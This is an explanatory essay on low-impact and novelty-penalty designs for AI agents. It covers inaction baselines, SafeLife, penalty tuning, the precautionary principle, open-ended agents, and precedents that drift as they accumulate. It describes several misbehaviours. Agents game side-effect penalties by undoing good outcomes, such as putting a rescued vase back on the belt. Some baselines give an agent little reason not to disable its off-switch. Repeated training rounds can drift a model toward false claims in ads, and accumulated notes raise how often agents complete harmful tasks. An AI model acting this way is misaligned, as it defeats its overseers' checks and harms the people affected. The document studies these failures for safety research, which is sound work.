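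### Compared with what?

The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works when only the agent causes change, but it penalises the agent for changes that others cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a tiny sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. They scored behaviour from 0 (the agent takes the sushi) to 1 (ideal). With no penalty, the agent scored 0.8. With relative reachability or AUP measured from the starting state, it scored 0, because it took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. An office assistant with this baseline might stop a colleague from closing an old account.

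The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. With this baseline, the agent has no reason to stop the customer from eating the sushi, since the customer would have eaten it anyway. But the baseline can lead to *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes the good it has done. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. It scored 0.98 with no penalty, but 0 with discounted relative reachability and the inaction baseline, because it rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is penalised at every later step if the vase is intact. If that penalty is 0.2 per step and 18 steps remain, putting the vase back avoids up to 3.6 points of penalty. Similarly, the office assistant might collect a payment, take its point and refund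 the money.

The *stepwise inaction* baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalised for each change only once, when it makes it, so it has no reason to undo the change later. Turner and colleagues introduced this baseline and tested it against several alternatives in five small grids.

| Version | Doesn't wedge the crate | Doesn't hit the person | Leaves the off-switch alone | Leaves the rescued vase safe | Lets a passing pallet through |
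|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, stepwise inaction, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Krakovna and colleagues later found that relative reachability also did well in the sushi, vase and crate tests when it used the stepwise baseline, so the choice of baseline explains much of the difference between the methods. They also found that penalties measured from the starting state did protect the off-switch. The disagreement may have arisen because they searched penalty strengths up to 300, while Turner and colleagues' version protected the switch only when λ was above 1.

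Comparing an action with a single step of inaction can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so disabling it now hardly changes what the agent can achieve. With an auxiliary goal of staying on, the one-step comparison gives a deviation of 1, while comparing with an actual shutdown gives 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at Turner and colleagues' discount of γ = 0.996. They fixed the problem by simulating several steps of inaction after each option and comparing the results.

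That repair causes problems when offsetting is desirable. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation predicts the broken vase, so the agent is penalised when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards does not reduce the penalty. Likewise, an office assistant that sends the wrong invoice would not reduce its penalty by sending a correction. The inaction baseline would encourage the correction, but it would also encourage the refund. No existing baseline permits desirable offsetting while preventing the undesirable kind.

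Doing nothing is also a poor standard for an agent that is driving a car, since the car would crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this standard would not penalise the agent for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* uses a baseline for a different purpose. It measures how good outcomes are, not how much they differ. The baseline value V∅ is the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, including improvements that people would go on making. The orthogonal value V⊥ is the value of a course of events unrelated to what anyone wants. A performance V is catastrophic to degree η if

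V ≤ η V⊥ + (1 − η) V∅.

In the paper's example grid, V∅ is about 7.8 and V⊥ is 0. Of the 7.8, about 4.1 comes from the state people have already created and 3.7 from their continuing work. An agent that froze everything in its starting state would score 4.1, so its performance would be catastrophic to a degree of 0.47. A penalty on change from the starting state would favour that agent. An agent that raised the value above 7.8 would do no harm by this definition, however much it changed. Impact measures can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones because they don't account for what people value.

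### SafeLife

All those tests used grids with at most a few dozen states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test and noted that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to the number of living neighbours. An agent earns points for building or removing patterns in certain colours. It earns nothing for leaving green patterns alone, so damage to those patterns measures its side effects. The agent can disturb a moving pattern just by walking up to it.

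Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, adapted AUP to SafeLife. The game has billions of states, so comparing the reachability of every pair was infeasible. They instead used a single auxiliary reward, produced by a small network trained to compress the agent's view of the grid into one number. They compared AUP with an agent that had no penalty and with one that was penalised for every cell that differed from its starting state.

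| Task | AUP's side effects, compared with no penalty | AUP's reward, compared with no penalty | Penalty on change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, but less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same | Fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
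| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

The crude penalty did well at limiting side effects in the three tasks where little moved by itself. When cells appeared at random, its agent wandered erratically and achieved almost nothing, for the same reason that a starting-state baseline fails in the sushi restaurant.

These results come from small agents trained for five or six million steps, and Turner and colleagues tested them on their training levels. The results also varied with the levels. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the same AUP settings left just over half of the side effects rather than 28%. Side effects tended to rise as the agents trained on more levels, although AUP beat the unpenalised agent at every setting, including one in which every level was new.

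### How strong should the penalty be?

In Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's small grids, λ had an upper limit of 1, above which the agent never finished. Reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the run, after which the agent could earn nothing from any auxiliary goal. This made the two sums in the penalty equal, so the agent received 1 − λ for finishing. In SafeLife, the agent became more conservative when λ rose from 0.1 to 0.5, and at higher settings it stopped moving.

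Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ until the agent behaves effectively, which reduces the risk of deploying one that isn't cautious enough. But a designer who does this can see only when the agent becomes useful, not when it stops being safe. Krakovna and colleagues chose β using a hidden score that included safety, but real designers don't have such a score.

In some environments, no value of λ works well. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* points out that many real systems are chaotic, so even a small movement eventually changes the weather. An agent that predicts consequences accurately will therefore predict a large impact from every action. A high λ then stops it from acting, while a low λ permits real damage along with harmless changes. The paper adds that this matters less for atypical actions, such as firing a weapon, than for typical ones,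 such as moving, which agents need for many tasks. This is a reason to combine an impact measure with some measure of familiarity.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust λ while the agent is running. In place of auxiliary goals they use overseers, which can be any programs that score actions. If overseer i gives action a the score q_i(s, a) and a₀ is a cautious default action, the penalty is

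Δ(s, a) = Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|.

The agent takes the action with the highest value of U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is its own estimate of the action's usefulness. After each step, the system observes the loss ℓ, which is 0 if the action did no harm, and updates the strength of the penalty:

λ_new = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the rate of harm that the designers will accept, and η is the size of the adjustment (not the degree of catastrophe, as above). With η = 0.1 and α = 10%, an action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01. λ stays steady if one action in ten is harmful, but if harm is more frequent, λ rises and the agent moves closer to the default.

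Overman and Bayati tested the method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures that records ethical violations such as deception and theft. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each available action was, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the actions on qualities such as honesty and fairness. The default was the action with the fewest violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum. Each result is an average over ten runs of 100 steps.

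| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

The violation rates stayed near or below their targets. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the agent with a 15% target earned about as much reward as the unrestrained one, but in *Pendragon Rising* even the agent with the loosest target earned about a fifth less.

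The experiment is better evidence about tuning than about detecting harm. Sonnet 4.5 also counted the violations for each action, and those counts determined both the default and the loss, so the system already had the information to pick the safest option. The method also has to learn from harmful actions how strong the penalty should be. Overman and Bayati say it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, and it can't be tuned on an event that must never happen.

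### Four cases

The office assistant example shows how novelty and impact can differ. Nobody has run these measures on such an assistant, so the entries in the table follow from the measures' definitions.

| Case | Example | Novelty test against the log | Whitelisting | Relative reachability and AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New and harmless | A new typeface on the reminder letter | Flags it | Penalises it if the categories distinguish typefaces | Little or no penalty |
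| New and harmful | Deleting the whole invoice archive | Flags it | Penalises it only if the categories cover what files contain | Large penalty |
| Familiar and large | The monthly payroll | Passes it | No penalty if payroll is on the list | Large penalty every month |
| Familiar and small | A routine reminder letter | Passes it | No penalty if reminders are on the list | Little or no penalty |

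An impact measure can separate the typeface from the archive, which a novelty test can't do, but it has more trouble separating the archive from the payroll, which a novelty test can do. Suppose that deleting the archive and running the payroll both have a deviation of 0.3. Any λ then penalises both equally, so only their rewards can distinguish them. That works if the designers gave the payroll a large reward and the deletion none. But if the assistant earns points for freeing disk space, a λ low enough to allow the payroll may also allow the deletion, even though the penalty was supposed to protect against that kind of mistake in the reward.

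Some harmful actions are new but small. When the assistant tells a client's customers about an unpaid bill, it sends a few short emails and deletes nothing. A novelty test that tracks recipients would flag them. AUP would penalise them heavily only if the auxiliary goals depended on the firm's reputation or its relationship with the client, and random goals defined over the assistant's files probably wouldn't. Paying a supplier twice for the same delivery is familiar and small, so probably none of these measures would stop it.

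## What good is lost if unprecedented outcomes are avoided?

The false alarms in the office example have done little harm so far, because a firm loses almost nothing if its assistant can't try a new typeface. But some of the best things people have done had no precedent either. In 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against smallpox, the disease was killing an estimated two million people a year, and nobody had ever wiped out a human disease. The last natural case occurred ten years later. An agent that treated every unprecedented outcome as unsafe would have tried to avoid eradicating smallpox.

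Only the last step of the smallpox eradication campaign was new. Doctors had vaccinated people against the disease since 1796, and many countries had already eliminated it. If Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent had run the campaign at a high enough level of caution, it would probably have left the last round of vaccinations to its mentor once that round was likely to eradicate the disease, as it does with the decisive coin flip.

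In 2026, AI systems produced many firsts. OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on October 6, a day that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, counted among the biggest in the history of mathematics. Seven weeks later, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reported a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about prime numbers. Another new result showed exactly how fast the work of multiplying large tables of numbers grows with their size, a question that had been open since the late 1960s. A ban on unprecedented outcomes would have prevented all of these results, and few people would have noticed the loss because the proofs would never have existed.

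### New content and new effects

One reply is that a new proof is a new piece of text, not a new kind of event in the world. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is a good test of this reply. In *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) reports that its research system found the proof while running a non-public Anthropic model.

The conjecture says that if a polynomial in many yes-or-no variables has values between 0 and 1 and varies appreciably, at least one variable must have a noticeable influence on it. The proof shows that this influence is at least about 1/d⁶, where d is the polynomial's degree. This matters for quantum computing because the chance that a quantum algorithm answers "yes" is a polynomial of this kind, with a degree of at most twice the number of times the algorithm reads its input. An ordinary computer can therefore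 read the most influential bit, then the next most influential, until the answer is nearly settled. For yes-or-no questions, it needs at most polynomially more reads than the quantum computer on most random inputs.

Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explained that the theorem rules out a kind of quantum speedup that most experts didn't believe in anyway. It has "zero effect" on Shor's algorithm, the quantum method for factoring large numbers, or on quantum simulations of physics and chemistry. Although the content was new, the immediate effects were ordinary. An AI system wrote a file, a proof checker accepted it, and experts read it.

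A novelty test that tracks effects, such as payments, access to systems and physical changes, would have allowed the proof, while one that tracks content would have flagged it. Cohen and Hutter's agent does not distinguish between effects and content, and is cautious about every event simple enough for a program to recognise. Programs are good at checking formal proofs, so an agent cautious enough to avoid ending humanity would probably also refuse to be the first to prove the conjecture.

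So it seems better to test for new effects than for new content, but the two are hard to separate. Mathematics has effects through the people who read it. In October, Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but expected mathematical progress to advance science and technology eventually. Some effects came sooner. One association of mathematicians condemned the release, and Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent weeks working through OpenAI's proof of a conjecture she had studied since about 2009. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) had foreseen this difficulty in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, where they pointed out that the mere fact that an AI had done something might get reported and discussed, and so affect economic policy or the future of AI.

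Other content is dangerous as soon as someone reads it. A fast way for ordinary computers to factor large numbers might also fit on a few pages, and it would break much of the encryption banks use. Telling it apart from the Aaronson-Ambainis proof requires judging what harm readers could do with the result, rather than how novel it is.

### When the threat is new as well

A harder objection is that an agent limited to precedent can offer only ordinary measures in an emergency, however extreme the danger. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth, and the only defence is a giant laser that nobody has ever fired. Both firing the laser and the extinction that would follow from waiting would be unprecedented.

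Cohen and Hutter's agent would hand such a decision to its mentor, which is sensible if the mentor knows what to do and has time to do it. Liaw and Plaut's agent, which has no mentor, would abstain.

Many emergencies with new causes can be handled with familiar remedies. Quarantine is centuries old but can still be used against a new disease, and nuclear plants get most of their safety from layers of routine protection rather than improvised emergency action. People can also create a precedent before they need one. In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small and harmless asteroid, and changed its orbit, so deflecting a dangerous asteroid would no longer be unprecedented. But people can rehearse only for threats that somebody has foreseen. AI safety researchers disagree about whether very powerful AI will call for some drastic, unrehearsed act or only for many modest improvements,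 and the history of other technologies may be a poor guide.

Armstrong and Levinstein use the asteroid to show how cautious AI systems could together produce one large effect that people want. They start with a single AI that is penalized for its impact, measured against a world where nobody switched it on. This AI would refuse to aim the laser, because saving the Earth is an enormous impact. So they divide the job between two AIs, with Alice supplying the horizontal coordinate and Bob the vertical one.

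The designers make Alice care only about worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses no matter what Alice does, because it has no vertical coordinate. Alice therefore gives the right horizontal coordinate, since doing so has little impact. Bob gives the vertical coordinate for the same reason, because it cares only about worlds in which Alice is off. In reality both are on, and the laser hits. Even if Alice is 99.9% sure that Bob is on, only the 0.1% chance that Bob is off affects its choice. The penalty still discourages Alice from escaping from its computer, because that would have a large impact in the worlds where Bob is off.

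The scheme also gets around a test for novelty, because each AI just outputs a number, as it may have done thousands of times before. Only the combination, which people decided on in advance, is unprecedented. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that this is often possible, because we can define the good we want much more easily than all the harms we don't. That is true of asteroids, but it doesn't help with discoveries nobody was looking for.

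The scheme also breaks down if Alice and Bob are robots that can see each other, because each has to act as if the other were off while watching it work, which leaves their behaviour undefined. Armstrong and Levinstein considered having each AI learn a general concept of low impact from worlds where the other is off, then apply it where the other is on. But the AI could learn the wrong concept, because "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on" also fits those worlds, just as "all emeralds are grue" fits every emerald examined. Small effects can also combine into a large one that nobody wanted. The proposed remedy is to make each AI indifferent to the others' existence and outputs, but Armstrong and Levinstein say this patches one problem and doesn't guarantee that there are no others.

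### Old risks and new ones

Lawyers and regulators debated unprecedented harm long before AI researchers did. The *precautionary principle* is the idea that people should guard against a possible harm before they have proof of it. Under a strong version in the United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature, activities should not proceed if people don't fully understand their potential adverse effects.

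The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts weak versions of the principle, such as the rule that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for ignoring a serious threat. Sunstein objects to the strong version, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Sunstein argues that this version "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Years of compulsory testing protect patients from bad drugs, but some people die waiting for drugs that would have saved them.

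Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some of the risks and ignore the rest. They feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, and they worry more about unfamiliar risks than familiar ones, even when the familiar ones are statistically larger.

A ban on novelty usually avoids the objection that it forbids everything, because the agent can still do whatever it did last time. But it avoids the objection only through the selective attention that Sunstein describes, since the ban is based on the risks of the new option and not on those of the old one. In a case like the asteroid, where waiting is also unprecedented, the ban does forbid every option.

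Peter Huber, an engineer and lawyer, described a similar bias in American regulation in 1983. Some agencies act like exorcists, removing existing hazards, while others act like gatekeepers, deciding which new ones to allow. The gatekeepers tend to be stricter. In an example from the Manhattan Institute's *Who Will Protect Us from Our Protectors?*, to limit workers' exposure to benzene, an old industrial chemical, regulators must prove a significant risk, but to sell a new bio-engineered pesticide, a company must prove that it is safe.

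This matters more because most new products replace something rather than only adding to existing risks, according to Huber, quoted in Regulation's *Redistributing Risk* (1985). A new power station, for example, displaces power from an older one, which often met laxer standards and stood closer to people's homes.

Suppose a firm's current method of paying suppliers sends ten payments a year to the wrong account. An AI assistant devises a new method that has a 90% chance of cutting the errors to two a year and a 10% chance of raising them to thirty. The expected number of errors is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8 a year, less than half the current rate, but a ban on novelty would keep the firm on its current method.

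Lost wealth can also lead to deaths. Econlib, an online economics library, cites Huber's estimate that a 15% rise in income reduces a 45-year-old male manufacturing worker's risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. The estimate doesn't show that any particular innovation will raise anyone's income by 15%.

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a test for this kind of bias and cites a survey of electricity customers in California. Among those with a reliable supply, 60.2% preferred to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among those with the less reliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it, and only 5.8% chose the reliable one. Both groups can't have started with the best deal, which suggests that some customers preferred their service because they already had it.

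Bostrom and Ord's reversal test applies when someone says that raising some quantity would be bad. They ask whether lowering it would also be bad. If so, the objector has to explain why the present level is better than those nearby, since very few points on a curve are peaks. The test can be applied to how often we let AI systems do things for the first time. Someone who opposes both more and less of this has to explain why the current amount is right.

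Bostrom and Ord allow that their reversal test can be answered by arguing that a long process of adaptation has brought a quantity close to its best value, as evolution probably has with the size of the human heart relative to the body. Amodei and colleagues' remark that the world is already fairly good is an argument of the same type. Such arguments are weaker when conditions have changed since the adaptation took place, and AI is changing conditions quickly. Clarke (2016), in a reply to Bostrom and Ord, argued that the test can also be answered in another way and is useful in fewer circumstances than they thought.

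The size of the change also matters. Suppose the best value of some quantity is one unit above the present one. Moving up by half a unit is an improvement, but moving three units in either direction makes things worse, because the result is two units too high or four too low. Bostrom and Ord say that the test is less decisive for very large changes. It is therefore a good argument against an agent that refuses every small innovation, but it does little to support an agent that makes large changes.

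### How large does the loss have to be?

Uncertainty alone doesn't favour caution. Bostrom and Ord point out that it does so only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. Suppose a novel act has a probability p of causing a loss L, and otherwise brings a gain G. It is worth avoiding if

p × L > (1 − p) × G.

If the loss is 1,000 times the gain, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. At that level of risk, 1,000 such acts would cause one disaster on average, and the gains from the other 999 would roughly offset it. The actual number could be higher or lower, and the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

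| Loss divided by gain | Avoid the act if its chance of harm is above | Chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 acts at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 1.0% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

The threshold is hard to apply to a novel act because the act has no record of its own. As a rule of thumb, we would need about 3,000 harmless trials to be confident that the chance of harm is below 0.1%.

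The gain from letting an agent act depends on what would happen if it held back. Aaronson thinks mathematicians would very likely have proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture themselves with some more years. If so, a ban on AI proofs would only have delayed the result by those years. Suppose a discovery is worth one unit a year for fifty years, and people would make it on their own ten years later. Holding the agent back then loses ten units rather than fifty. If the possible loss from acting is 1,000 units, the probability of that loss above which holding back is better falls from 4.8% to 1%. That supports waiting for a theorem about polynomials, but a ten-year delay in eradicating smallpox would have meant about twenty million deaths at the 1967 rate.

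In the payments example, the firm can recover from a disaster. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that ruin is different because nothing later can make up for it. They would reserve the precautionary principle for harms that could be irreversible and spread through a whole system, such as human extinction, and use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harms. In their view, people can judge from how a system is connected whether harm could spread, even if nobody can say what the harm would be. By that standard, an assistant that emails one client poses a local risk, while one that updates software on every firm's computers may pose a systemic one.

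This is the best reason to limit a presumption against novelty instead of dropping it. A limited presumption would allow new typefaces, most new theorems and the new payment method, but would still apply to acts that could end everything. Taleb and colleagues go further, arguing that anyone who keeps taking a small risk of ruin will eventually be ruined, so people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable. Ruin is eventually certain if the risk stays the same each time. But if the first act carries a risk of 0.1% and each later act carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk never exceeds 0.2%, however many acts there are. People can therefore keep taking new steps without making ruin inevitable, if what they learn from each step reduces the risk of the next fast enough.

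They also treat the harm from ruin as infinite, so no gain can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. Sunstein's objection applies here when both options risk ruin. If the asteroid has a 90% chance of killing everyone and the laser has a 1% chance, both options have infinite expected harm, so comparing them this way doesn't show which is better. If the harm is finite, however large, firing the laser is clearly better.

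A focus on ruin also does not settle which technologies are dangerous enough to restrict. Taleb and colleagues want severe limits on genetically modified crops but consider the harm from nuclear energy comparatively limited. Sunstein warns that blocking the same crops might cause many deaths in poor countries by depriving people of cheaper and healthier food.

### Leaving the first step to people

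A cautious agent might keep many of these gains if people took the first step. For example, once the office manager has tried the new payment method, Cohen and Hutter's agent could use it too. This works well when people know what to try and can do it themselves. If an agent had left the last round of smallpox vaccinations to people, almost nothing would have been lost. But no one could have taken the first step towards the Aaronson-Ambainis proof for the agent without already having the proof.

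The agent could instead propose without acting, for example by writing out the proof and leaving a person to decide what to do with it. Cohen and Hutter's design doesn't obviously allow even that, because writing the proof down would be the unprecedented event. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid the same problem by exempting one message from the impact penalty, which still applies to everything else the AI does. The AI then can't exert much influence by other routes, but the message is as dangerous as it would be without the penalty.

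A proposed safer variant allows the AI to make good outcomes more likely, but not to produce outcomes that were out of reach before. Suppose an AI has to pick the best of 1,000 stocks. Without the AI, someone picks at random and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the winner. The designers require that, if the AI picks the winner, the resulting world should resemble one in which a person picked it by luck. The drawback is that this method helps less with more original ideas, because random guessing is less likely to produce them. For example, the chance of randomly typing a given 1,000-character proof from a set of 30 symbols is about 1 in 10¹⁴⁷⁷.

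Proposals are safest where checking them is much easier than discovering them, as in mathematics. Lean, the program that accepted the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, checks each logical step. But a proof can be checked before people understand it. Some of the October results had Lean certificates on the day of release, when almost no human had understood any of the proofs.

No program can check a new drug or a new way of running a power grid the way Lean checks a proof. People have to try them, and they usually limit the damage by starting small. A trial on twenty volunteers exposes only twenty people to an unknown harm, and its result makes the next trial less risky. The case for continuing requires risk to fall in this way from one step to the next. But some plans can't be tried on a small scale, and approval from someone who can't judge such a plan adds delay and very little safety.

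## Can novelty be defined for an agent whose work is to produce new things?

The designs described so far treat a new act as an exception, but some agents are meant to produce new things. A firm that asks its assistant to write advertisements wants new ones, and a research agent that only repeats known results is of little use. Researchers call such a system *open-ended*.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a formal definition. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as advertisements, aircraft designs or strategies for a game. An observer studies them in order and tries to predict later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing only the first t artifacts, and E for an average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

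- *Novelty*: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- *Learnability*: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The first condition is that, for an observer who stops watching, something more surprising is always still to come. The second is that an observer who keeps watching predicts better than one who stopped. A television showing random static fails the first condition, because nothing is new once the observer has learned the statistics of the static. A television that is constantly switched between unrelated channels fails the second, because the earlier channels don't help to predict the next one.

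A novelty penalty discourages an assistant from meeting the first condition. Suppose the firm's test compares each advertisement with what an observer knew after the first ten. That observer's expected error might be 3 for advertisement 20, 5 for advertisement 40 and 7 for advertisement 60. If the penalty is proportional to the error, an open-ended assistant's penalty will keep growing. If the penalty stops the error from rising, the assistant is no longer open-ended. The error could rise forever without passing a fixed limit, as in 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2, but the increases would have to shrink towards zero.

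The second condition suggests solving this by letting the observer keep watching. Someone who has read the first 59 advertisements might have an expected error of only 1 for the sixtieth. With a limit of 4, the frozen observer flags advertisements 40 and 60, while the up-to-date observer might flag none.

### Fifty small steps

Updating the observer means adding each accepted act to the reference history, so that it becomes a precedent for later acts. The difficulty is that small steps can then add up to a large departure. Suppose an act passes the test if it lies within 0.5 units of some precedent, and the agent takes 50 steps of 0.1 units in the same direction. Each step is well within the limit, but the agent ends up 5 units from where it started, ten times the limit. If the history is frozen at the start, the agent can take only five of these steps before it has to stop.

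| What joins the reference history | When the agent has to stop | Distance after up to 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | After 5 steps | 0.5 |
| Every accepted act | Never | 5 |
| Only acts that people have reviewed | After every 5 steps, until a review | 5, with nine reviews on the way |
| Every accepted act, with a second limit of 2 units from the start | After 20 steps | 2 |

The direction of the steps matters as much as their number. Fifty steps in random directions would typically end only about 0.7 units away, because they would mostly cancel out. Steps go in the same direction when something rewards each of them in the same way, as with the reminder letter that became a little firmer every week.

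Open-ended systems also produce large changes through small steps. POET, one of the systems that Hughes and colleagues discuss, evolves obstacle courses alongside the agents that cross them. Each change to a course is small, so an observer can learn from the course's ancestry, but the courses eventually become too hard for an agent to learn from scratch. A limit on the size of each change would therefore hardly constrain POET.

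Freezing the history limits how much an agent can usefully learn. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, make this limit exact in a simple setting where an agent repeatedly picks one action and receives a reward. They object that an agent could keep producing new and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. Under their definition, learning is open-ended only if the amount of information about the world that an agent needs to reach its level of reward keeps growing in proportion to time. With a finite list of actions, that amount can never exceed the logarithm of the list's length. An assistant limited to 400 precedents therefore needs at most ln 400, or about 6 nats, to choose the best one, and learning more about the world can't improve its choice. The limit applies to single choices, so an agent with 30 permitted keys could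 still write something new, but the novelty test would then have to examine whole texts, almost all of which are new.

Developers already use moving references when they train language models. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that a KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy can come to dominate training, so the model improves less and less. The remedy is to periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares such resets with keeping the original reference and weakening the penalty to half its original strength in the second round, a third in the third, and so on. The resets worked better in practice, although in theory both methods have the same best policy in every round if the earlier rounds ran to completion.

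By that equivalence, ten rounds of training with a full-strength penalty and regular resets can move a model as far as a penalty a tenth as strong would have allowed. Suppose an assistant's base policy puts a false claim in 1 of every 22,026 advertisements, false claims earn one extra point, and the penalty strength is 1. After one round of training, the best policy makes a false claim in about 1 of every 8,100 advertisements. After ten rounds with resets, it makes one in half of them. No single round moves the policy by more than about 0.12 nats, but the final policy is 4.3 nats from the original.

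### Precedents that were harmless one by one

Counting only acts that people have reviewed seems a sensible compromise, but reviewers can drift too. If they compare each advertisement with the last one they approved, they may approve all nine stages. They also need to see the starting point, as the second limit in the table requires. A waiting period would also help, because it gives harm time to show. If an act became a precedent only after 30 days without a complaint, and each step had to wait for the one before, 50 steps would take about four years.

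Human review is also slow. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) reports that FunSearch, an AI system that looks for new mathematical programs, needed about a million iterations to find a useful method of packing items into bins. At one minute per iteration, a person would need about eight working years to review them all.

A more serious problem is that individually harmless precedents can be harmful together. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write notes on the tasks they finish and consult the most relevant ones for each new task. The agents collected notes only from harmless tasks before the researchers gave them harmful ones, and the underlying language models did not change. On a test for agents that use a web browser, GPT-4o carried out 50%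 of the harmful tasks with its notes and 37% without them. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the figures were 23% and 17%. The rate rose for all seven models on all three tests, and when the agents kept adding notes as they worked, no model returned to its original level of safety.

The content of the notes caused the change. GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful browser tasks with the notes it had gathered as it worked, and 38% when Zhao and colleagues replaced them with extra instructions of the same length. The notes describe how to get things done and rarely when to refuse, so they make the agent more likely to act. Adding notes about refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

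None of these agents used a novelty test, so the study doesn't measure how well one would work. But it shows a weakness in reviewing precedents one at a time, since a reviewer who read every note would have found nothing wrong with any of them. The developer has to test the notes together by checking how the agent behaves when it has all of them.

### Whose history?

Hughes and colleagues define novelty relative to an observer, and illustrate this with a series of aircraft designs. A mouse finds the designs new but can't learn from them, an engineering student finds them new and learns from them, and a superintelligent alien finds nothing new in them. Likewise, if a firm replaces its novelty monitor with a more knowledgeable one, fewer acts will look new, although the acts are no safer.

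Hughes and colleagues give priority to human observers when considering safety. An AI system may remember far more than people can, so it may still find its own work learnable after people can no longer follow it. People also forget what they have learned. A reader who works through ever harder encyclopedia articles will eventually forget the definition of a derivative, which makes an article on the chain rule harder to follow.

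Whether an act is novel depends on the record it is compared with, as well as on the observer. A test could compare the act with what this agent has done, with what all the developer's agents have done, or with what people have done. The broadest record is right for deciding whether a theorem is a discovery, but it is a poor guide to danger, as the cyberattacks of 2026 showed. Using the agent's own record makes the test stricter, but every new copy of the agent starts with an empty record.

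A record shared by all of a developer's agents avoids those repeated questions, but it also spreads mistakes. Suppose 10,000 offices use the same assistant, and each office's manager has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly approving the same harmful message. If each office has a separate record, about ten will treat the message as normal. With a shared record, a single approval makes all 10,000 treat it as normal, and the chance of at least one approval is 99.995%. A developer could require approvals from many offices before an act counts as a shared precedent, but an act that is safe in most offices may still be harmful in one.

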